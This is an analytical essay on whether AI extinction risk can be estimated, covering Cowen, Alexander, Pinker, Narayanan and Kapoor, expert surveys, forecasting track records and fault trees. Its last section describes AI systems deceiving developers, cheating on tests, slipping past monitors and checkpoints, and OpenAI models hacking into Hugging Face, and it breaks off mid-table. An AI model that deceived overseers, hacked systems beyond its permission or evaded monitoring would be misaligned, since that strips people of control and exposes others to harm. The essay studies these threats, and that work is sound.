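Some dismissals of AI risk rest only on not knowing what will happen. Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, named the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain and we have no idea how it could go. He was criticizing Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution and had introduced Pinker's complaint about chains of assumptions there with the remark that "my view is not far from his".

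Cowen (2023) argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He also suspected that arguing about the future makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how it might hold together.

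Alexander couldn't tell how Cowen's argument was supposed to show that we are safe, so he considered three possible readings. He tested them on an imaginary alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. The first reading was that things rarely kill all of humanity, but no starship has come before, so there is no record to reassure us. The second was that death is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 per cent chance, but then we could make ourselves safer just by inventing more harmless outcomes. The third was that a danger has no probability until somebody proves it. Alexander rejects this because when we can't prove something either way, we have to make a best guess.

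Alexander then made a mistake similar to the one he had found in the second reading. He wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, there is a 50 per cent chance that the aliens in the starship have come mainly to kill us, 50 per cent that they have come mainly to trade and 50 per cent that they have come mainly to study us, which adds up to an impossible 150 per cent. Total ignorance doesn't justify a high probability any more than a low one. A reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* rightly says that radical uncertainty should make the optimists more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic.

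Engineers who track satellites face a related problem, which *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses under the name "probability dilution". When two satellites seem to be on a collision course, less accurate data can lower the calculated chance of a collision. In a simplified example with invented figures, the satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and our best guess is that they will meet exactly. If the typical error in that guess is 100 metres, the chance of a collision is about 8 per cent. If the error is 1,000 metres, it is about 0.8 per cent. The lower figure may correctly describe what we know, since two random paths rarely cross. But the satellites are no safer, and an operator could lower the calculated chance just by discarding data. When the figure is low because the data are poor, the sensible response is to take better measurements.

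Cowen's position is better than Alexander's summary of it. He expected a great deal of disruption and supported work on alignment. To people who ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he replied that we are already leaving a long period of calm, with or without AI, so staying where we are isn't an option. He thought we might as well gain something from the change, including help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If he is right that every course is uncertain, then uncertainty alone isn't a reason to stop, a point Alexander's post doesn't address. But uncertainty isn't a reason to go ahead either, and Cowen said we should "take the plunge" because he expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-term prediction about AI that he had just said nobody is good at making.

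### Odds that are not small

Chappell chose a low figure so that as many people as possible could accept it. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is much greater. In 2023, published estimates ranged from 2 per cent (Scott Aaronson) to more than 90 per cent (Yudkowsky), with the philosopher William MacAskill at 3 per cent.

The two figures of Alexander's that Pinker mocked measure different things. The one in three comes from 2023 and refers to extinction by AI. The one in five comes from *My AI Opinions*, which he published in June 2026. It is the chance that the first AIs past the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop them, will want to eliminate us. He thinks the chance would be 50 per cent if companies did no more for safety than ordinary business incentives require. He adds that if those AIs spare us, there is still a 30 per cent chance that humanity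 permanently loses its prospects in some other way, for example under a regime with abhorrent values. Once AIs have passed that point, his estimates therefore imply a total existential risk of

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

or 44 per cent, more than twice the figure for extinction alone.

Few people would board a plane with a one in five chance of crashing, and nobody needs a special theory of tiny probabilities to take such odds seriously. Objections to "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands action by attaching an enormous stake to a tiny probability, don't apply to Alexander or to the AI researchers who gave at least 10 per cent in the survey he cites.

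Alexander and Pinker disagree about facts, and new evidence could move either of them. Alexander's estimate depends partly on whether an AI that can solve alignment arrives before one that can overpower us, because the first could help protect us from the second. He is encouraged that language models seem "surprisingly friendly", but worried that many of them already cheat at tasks they are given. Pinker doubts that AI will improve that much. Alexander recalls a debate in 2022 about GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 solved the problem easily. This shows that waiting a year or two can settle parts of their disagreement, though it doesn't show that Pinker is wrong about extinction.

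If Pinker won the argument about facts, Alexander would have to lower his figure a lot, but Chappell could still say that a 1 per cent chance deserves some attention. To answer Chappell, Pinker would have to show that the risk is negligible, or that we should ignore it even if it isn't.

### Whether any imagined catastrophe would qualify

A sceptic can rightly reply that the critics need observations too. Nobody has seen an asteroid hit a city, but we fear one because we have seen craters, and we fear nuclear war because we have seen what one bomb does. The critics should concede this, but they can still reject the demand for direct evidence of the final harm. Alexander gives the example of the early Covid-19 pandemic, when some doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus could spread between people, because nobody had yet done a study. They did have indirect evidence, since the related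 SARS virus had spread that way in 2003. A rule that allows indirect evidence is much more reasonable than the observable-threat rule, and Pinker already follows it when he worries about asteroids.

Another objection is that the argument sets no limit on precautions. If a 1 per cent chance of extinction justifies some, it may seem to justify almost any. Chappell rejects that conclusion in *X-Risk Agnosticism*, where he says that spending 99.9 per cent of the world's resources on existential risks would be fanatical and that spending 0.001 per cent would be imprudently little. The larger figure is about 100,000 times the smaller, so the range gives little guidance on how much to spend. His argument can defeat the claim that we should do nothing, but the right amount depends on how much good the next pound would do here compared with elsewhere, which the argument doesn't establish.

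Sceptics worry most that the same case could be made for any disaster somebody dreams up. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter under Chappell's essay, pointed out that intelligent people also believe in alien visitors and telepathy. Hinduism has 1.2 billion followers, including far more professors and scientists than expect human-level AI soon, and a great deal is at stake if it is true. Bouchard asked whether everyone must therefore give it at least a 1 per cent chance. David Mathers, who had defended Chappell, replied that telepathy and the supernatural conflict with known physics, while advanced AI doesn't. He also mentioned the enormous sums companies are spending to build it, and that even the sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun often suggest it could arrive in about twenty years. But Mathers admitted that it is hard to say how far we should defer to experts on claims that fall between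 textbook science and the plainly supernatural.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* gives extinction by AI a probability of a few per cent, then asks whether this number comes only from a reluctance ever to say zero or from arguments about the particular ways extinction could happen. If it comes only from reluctance, the same number would apply equally well to any invented threat.

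A critic who wants to distinguish AI from an invented threat must first describe a cause that is consistent with known science and show that it is operating or could be soon. AI meets this condition better than most imagined disasters because several rich companies are trying to build what the critics fear.

The critic must also point to observations that would be less likely if the threat were unreal. If H is the claim that people will fail to control a superintelligence and E is some piece of evidence, then E supports H only if

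P(E | H) / P(E | not H) > 1

Models' deception and cheating during tests are evidence of this kind, because we would expect such behavior if training often fails to produce the goals that developers want. But we would also expect some of it if AI is merely an unreliable tool, as Newport believes. The behavior is probably more likely under the first explanation than the second, and the two sides disagree about how much more likely.

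Finally, the critic must show that the proposed precaution would lower the risk, and that there isn't an equally good case for doing the reverse. Suppose I claim that a machine under the Greenland ice will destroy the world if we build too many wind turbines. You could claim, with as much evidence, that it will do so if we build too few, so neither claim gives anyone a reason to act. Cowen's claim that AI could protect us from other existential risks is better supported than either of these, so critics who want to slow AI down have to answer it, though those who only want more alignment research don't. Cowen has funded some of that research himself.

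## Can an event without precedent be given a probability?

Anyone who wants governments to act on a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of extinction has to say where the figure comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can do so convincingly. They object when a government limits people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to those who lose out, such as businesses that depend on openly released models. They don't mind estimating the risk as an academic exercise, and they accept that forecasts may help a private company.

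### Counting, calculating and guessing

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count past cases, as a car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. The result depends on which drivers the insurer counts, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing the right cases is harder in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons. Narayanan and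 Kapoor reply that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend we could extend into the future. An estimate based on those deaths would probably be very low, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear.

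Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, which has worked for one existential risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a much larger one should occur. Physicists can work out, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would darken the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. Pinker distrusted this kind of extrapolation for wars, but asteroid impacts are purely physical. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by guessing how much computing a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far less reliable than the asteroid ones, and the resulting estimate doesn't address loss of control.

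The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. We often trust the judgement of someone with a good record, such as an experienced doctor, without an explanation. But if a forecaster who had called many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

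### Whether a record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a very long record could hide a habit of exaggerating rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1 per cent from G. A standard way to grade them is the logarithmic score,

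S = ln(q)

where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. G does worse only on events with a true probability below the floor, ε = 0.01. These make up a fraction ε of all events, and G loses roughly ε on each of them on average, so F's overall lead is of the order of ε², or 0.0001. Luck moves the scores far more than that. To be confident that F is better, we would need around

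N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

forecasts from each of them. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need around a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

This goes too far, because in their example F and G forecast different events and almost none of those events are rare. Testing forecasts of rare events directly would be much quicker. If G gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated disasters, G should expect about three of them to happen. If each really had a one-in-a-million chance, probably none would. If G's figure were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so 300 forecasts with no disaster would count against G. Such a test can catch gross exaggeration, but it can't show that someone who is accurate about 300 floods, coups and bank failures will also be accurate about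 superintelligence, so the problem of the missing reference class remains.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about progress and want more forecasts of measurable milestones, but they doubt that we can learn much about extinction from a good record on those forecasts.

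Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to study it. The logarithmic score may add to the effect, since a forecaster who gives 0 to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to lean high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons people might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for legislators, but it doesn't lower the risk. They also state that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. We can sometimes compare two policies without knowing the size of a risk, just as we can know that seat belts save lives without knowing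 how many people will crash. But the comparison still needs evidence about what each policy would do.

### A base rate of zero

A simpler sceptical argument is that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero. The count is right, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero. Our species has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction were r in each century, the chance of surviving all of them would be

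(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰

which is about 5 per cent when r is one in a thousand. Leaving aside the selection effect that Torres described, our survival therefore suggests that the risk per century has been below about one in a thousand.

Humanity's long survival is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, which have been a danger all along. For AI, we would need to know what share of the species that built a superintelligence were wiped out by it. As far as we know, no species has built one, so that base rate is 0/0, which is undefined. The lack of a precedent doesn't rule an event out, since no single bomb had destroyed a city by 1944 and one destroyed Hiroshima the next year.

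### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers regularly estimate the chance of accidents that nobody has seen. They draw a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. If the accident requires several failures at once, they multiply the probabilities of those failures. If any one of several rare failures would be enough, they add the probabilities. They can do this without a record of the accident itself because the smaller failures are common enough to count.

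Imagine a reactor that overheats if it loses outside power and neither of its two emergency generators starts. If the power fails once in 100 years, and each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, the chance of overheating in any year is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000004

or four in a million. This assumes that the failures are independent. If one power cut in a hundred comes with a flood that drowns both generators, the flood adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the total is 26 times as high as before. Something similar happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami then flooded the generators.

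In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that used fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Four years later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when American power reactors had run for a combined total of fewer than 1,000 years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of such an accident so soon would have been under 5 per cent, so the estimate was probably too low. The fault trees were more useful for finding weak points than for their final number, since the study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident.

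A fault tree for AI might include training that produces the wrong goals, tests that fail to reveal them, a monitoring system that misses the first signs and a shutdown attempt that comes too late. Researchers can measure some of these on existing models, for example by counting how often a monitor catches a model cheating. But a more capable model may be harder to catch, so the measured rate may not apply to it. Unlike a generator, a hostile AI might also wait to act until it could do the most damage, and several safeguards would then tend to fail together. If the machine was more inventive than the engineers, they couldn't be sure they had thought of every branch. The tree could still show which safeguards matter most, but its total would depend on guesses for several of the most important branches.

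### The arithmetic of chains

Pinker's objection that each added assumption compounds our ignorance has a simple mathematical form. If a disaster needs six steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26 per cent. If each step has a probability of 0.5, the chance is 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 per cent. People who find every step of a story plausible can therefore easily overrate the story. The result is also very sensitive to guesswork, since many of us couldn't say whether a step we had never seen deserved 0.5 or 0.8.

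The probability given to each step should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. Someone asked without any context whether an AI will secretly copy itself to other computers might say 10 per cent. But at this point in the story the AI is already far more capable than people, has goals its makers didn't intend and has deceived them about those goals, so the answer should be higher. A sceptic who uses 10 per cent for this step will get a total that is too low.

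The result also depends on which steps are included in the chain. Somebody could say that humanity survives only if six things all go right, from honest testing to cooperation between governments. If each has a probability of 0.8, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. Neither calculation is worth much until we know which steps are necessary.

There may also be several ways for a disaster to happen. If there are four independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

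1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.115

or 11.5 per cent. Someone could therefore think "AI 2027" very unlikely, along with every other published scenario, and still put the total risk above one in ten. The actual routes aren't independent, since most of them need a superintelligence and would all disappear if nobody could build one. Depending on how much the four routes overlap, the total could be anywhere from 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

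*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry for an essay contest, gives each step in such a chain a range of possible values instead of a single number. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 per cent. Bates warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. But a risk that is probably low can still have a worrying average. If there is a nine in ten chance that the risk is 1 per cent, and a one in ten chance that it is 50 per cent, a weighted average like Chappell's gives an overall risk of nearly 6 per cent. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions has to use that average, because nobody knows whether the true risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

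### When the calculation may be wrong

A very low estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. The researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had good arguments that it wouldn't, but those arguments give the risk only if they contain no mistake. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full risk is

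P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Take an argument that puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05 per cent, which is 500 times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

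Experts do make such mistakes. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the blast.

The correction makes it hard to defend an extremely low estimate of AI risk. To say that the risk is one in a million after allowing for mistakes, a sceptic would need an argument so reliable that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk if there is one, was below one in a million, and no argument about future machines is that reliable. But the 5 per cent in the example is a guess, and a different guess could give 0.001 per cent or 0.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a similar warning from Bostrom and call it reasonable. They add that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so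 forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice will end up guessing.

Very high estimates also need correcting for the chance that the argument behind them is unsound. If an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but it has only a 50 per cent chance of being sound and the risk would otherwise be 2 per cent, the overall estimate falls to 46 per cent.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

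In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about existential risks could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams over several months, and those who persuaded others earned money. Because the organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 for decades, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

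Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they use its results to criticise it. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. According to the tournament's report, few people changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found speculation much like anyone else's and no quantitative models of what would happen after someone built a powerful AI.

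The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20 per cent chance. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but even one of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The groups were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. So the sceptics' low figure for this century seems to depend a good deal on their expectation that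 change will be slow.

Surveys reach many more people but give them no chance to argue. The research group AI Impacts has run several, led by Katja Grace. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. For one version, the median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. The results of the 2024 round, in which over half gave at least 10 per cent, came out only in September 2026. Alexander expects that current numbers would be higher, which is plausible after the events of this autumn, but answers from 2024 cannot confirm it.

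Newer panels have mostly asked about lesser disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business carried on as usual, and that five would still have such a chance with practical precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or losses of 100 billion dollars, and a bad enough computer failure could cause losses that large without killing anyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the chance at roughly 25 per cent that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. This is relevant to the fear of permanent tyranny, though authoritarian governments often fall.

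The highest recent figures come from individuals and differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two of them alongside Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

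A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why it is hard to estimate AI risk without assuming something about safety efforts. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. We can't ask the same about AI, because it wouldn't exist without people. The companies that make it more capable also try to make it controllable, since customers want a product that follows instructions, so there is no clear case in which nobody takes precautions. Two researchers may therefore agree about the technology even though one says 5 per cent because she expects enormous safety efforts and the other says 50 per cent because he expects none.

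### What the wording and the sample do

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 could depend heavily on the format of the answer. When it asked for a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people evidently have no particular number in mind, only a sense that the risk is small, which they might write as either 5 per cent or one in several million.

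AI researchers are more used to numbers, but wording affects their estimates too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later than the one for human-level machine intelligence. The two dates should be close, since a machine that could do every task in a job could do the job. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Her surveys do show whether they believe this, but van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat their answers as measurements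 of the danger.

Researchers in the University College London survey answered an open question about what worried them most. Karanam reports that only 3 per cent named an existential threat and that this answer didn't reach the top ten. Even the leading answer, malicious use, got only 11 per cent, so 3 per cent is not as low as it sounds beside the results from AI Impacts.

A precise question can also fail to measure what matters. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined a match by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think passing exams showed that a machine could even replace workers.

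Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording and the date account for some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction by AI are likely to be worried already.

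AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by inviting people who have published at leading conferences and journals. It expanded from two such venues to six in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. Those invited can still ignore the email, and choosing a career in AI may reflect a belief that the technology is powerful. If so, the surveys lean towards high estimates, though nobody knows by how much.

We also learn less from agreement than the number of answers suggests. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 models from 33 developers and got a typical answer of about 10 per cent. Kauk doesn't count these as independent judgements, since the models probably learned the figure from published polls. Human experts read the polls too, so their answers may not be independent either. The surveys show that the worry is widespread,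 but we can't use them to determine whether the right figure is 0.4 or 10 per cent.

### Who has been right about AI progress

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but many of the same people have made predictions about AI that we can check. Pinker's record is poor, at least by Alexander's account. Pinker expressed doubts about AI in 2019 and guessed wrong about GPT-3's successors in 2022. In 2023, Pinker noted that a chatbot couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Whether it has depends on what one measures. An opponent chose these examples, and none included a probability, so we can't score them properly, but AI did better than Pinker expected each time.

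In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better. He suggested that AI tools might improve steadily but gradually, and that superintelligence might come to seem unserious. He presented this as a possibility, not a firm prediction, and allowed that programming could change dramatically, but his article was still a bad guide to the following year.

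Like the sceptics, many forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. The experts gave 8.6 per cent. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in summer 2025. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with what happened. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project Todd had joined. AI had reached 94 per cent by September. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were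 a little too optimistic.

"AI 2027" has done well so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described, but it underestimated sales. It had the leading AI company earning 38 billion dollars a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around 65 billion by then.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering count for some well-known public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five famous predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, and several may have been wrong mainly about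 timing. Todd found that what company leaders promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Hinton's mistake was different, because recognising disease in a scan is only part of a radiologist's job.

People who worry about extinction don't seem to exaggerate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts of performance on AI research tasks in 2025 were mostly accurate.

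### The test from mathematics

AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 surprised nearly everyone. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 the median AI researcher surveyed by AI Impacts didn't expect AI to solve an open problem of that kind until about 2054. The panel of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was asked an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The panel gave this a 60 per cent chance, though a quarter of its members said 30 per cent or less. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted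 such progress, and Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

These results support Dotterrer's reply to Newport that models can produce things nobody has written before. They don't test Pinker's point about the need for experiments, because a proof requires no new observations. A computer can also check every step of a proof, so an AI can make millions of mistakes and lose almost nothing, whereas someone trying to make a new virus has to wait for cells to grow and may learn little from a failed experiment.

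Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or national income by now, and it hasn't had one. So far, people have underestimated what AI can do but judged fairly well how slowly it would change the economy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between AI's capabilities and their effects.

### From capability to extinction

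To see how much these records can tell us about extinction, we can divide the risk into three parts:

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(L | S) × P(E | L)

S means that somebody builds a superintelligence, L that people then lose control of it, and E that everyone dies as a result. Predictions about benchmarks and mathematics bear mainly on S. If a sceptic raised P(S) from 20 to 80 per cent because of them, and nothing else changed, the total would quadruple. The tournament's median superforecaster would go from 0.38 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, still well below the figures of Hubinger or Alexander. Faster progress might also raise P(L | S), because people would have less time to prepare, but there is no record of predictions about that. "AI 2027" has been fairly accurate about the years in which companies build and sell better models, but its account of what a superintelligence would do remains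 untested.

Pinker based his expectation that AI would falter on the same theory of intelligence that he uses to argue against superintelligence. That theory has produced several bad predictions, so it now deserves less trust. These failures don't weaken his separate argument that an intelligent machine needn't want power, because solving the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't show what a machine would do with power.

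Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who relied on these numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because trained forecasters had usually done better than specialists. The specialists have since done better at forecasting AI progress. That weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent, but it doesn't show that 3 per cent is right.

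## Would the danger be visible in time to act?

If we can't tell from forecasts whether the risk of extinction is 0.4 or 10 per cent, a government might prefer to watch for trouble and act when it comes. Much of engineering became safe this way. Boilers burst, engineers worked out why, and inspectors learned what to look for. This could work for AI if serious danger comes only after smaller failures that people recover from. It would fail if the danger arrived suddenly or if AI systems concealed it.

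Pinker counts on testing to reveal a faulty machine in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor count on the slow spread of AI, but the machine in the "AI 2027" scenario gets past its makers' checks. Waiting for a sign of danger also works only if somebody understands the sign and is able to act on it.

### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the hopeful view as an argument about checkpoints. Its proponents accept that superintelligence may be possible and may have goals that conflict with ours, but they think people would have several chances to stop before such a machine could kill everyone. People would have to build it, give up control of the electricity and chips it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off.

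In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve us while it depended on us for power and hardware, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt suggested that humans would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from people misusing AI.

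Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into systems it had no permission to use, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence, which includes superhuman planning and persuasion. Pinker doubts that such a system is possible, so this argument won't persuade him. It does work against someone who accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could exist, but expects to outwit it.

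They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. Developers have often failed to predict what a new model would be able to do, and the tools for examining a model's internals can produce plausible but wrong explanations. On agreement, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. They doubt that companies which wouldn't stop then will stop when more money is at stake. That may be too pessimistic, since an accident can persuade a company that wasn't moved by an open letter. OpenAI suspended some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its models attacked another firm.

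The argument also skips a step, because people can have an opportunity to act without being able to use it. A driver who passes five exits has five chances to leave the motorway, but they don't help if she doesn't know that the bridge ahead has collapsed. As with Narayanan and Kapoor's layers of defence, several checkpoints add little protection if the same ignorance would lead people to pass them all.

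### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the models the company offers to the public. The company didn't know whose AI it was.

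Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. A fuller account followed in August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It gives this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal system |
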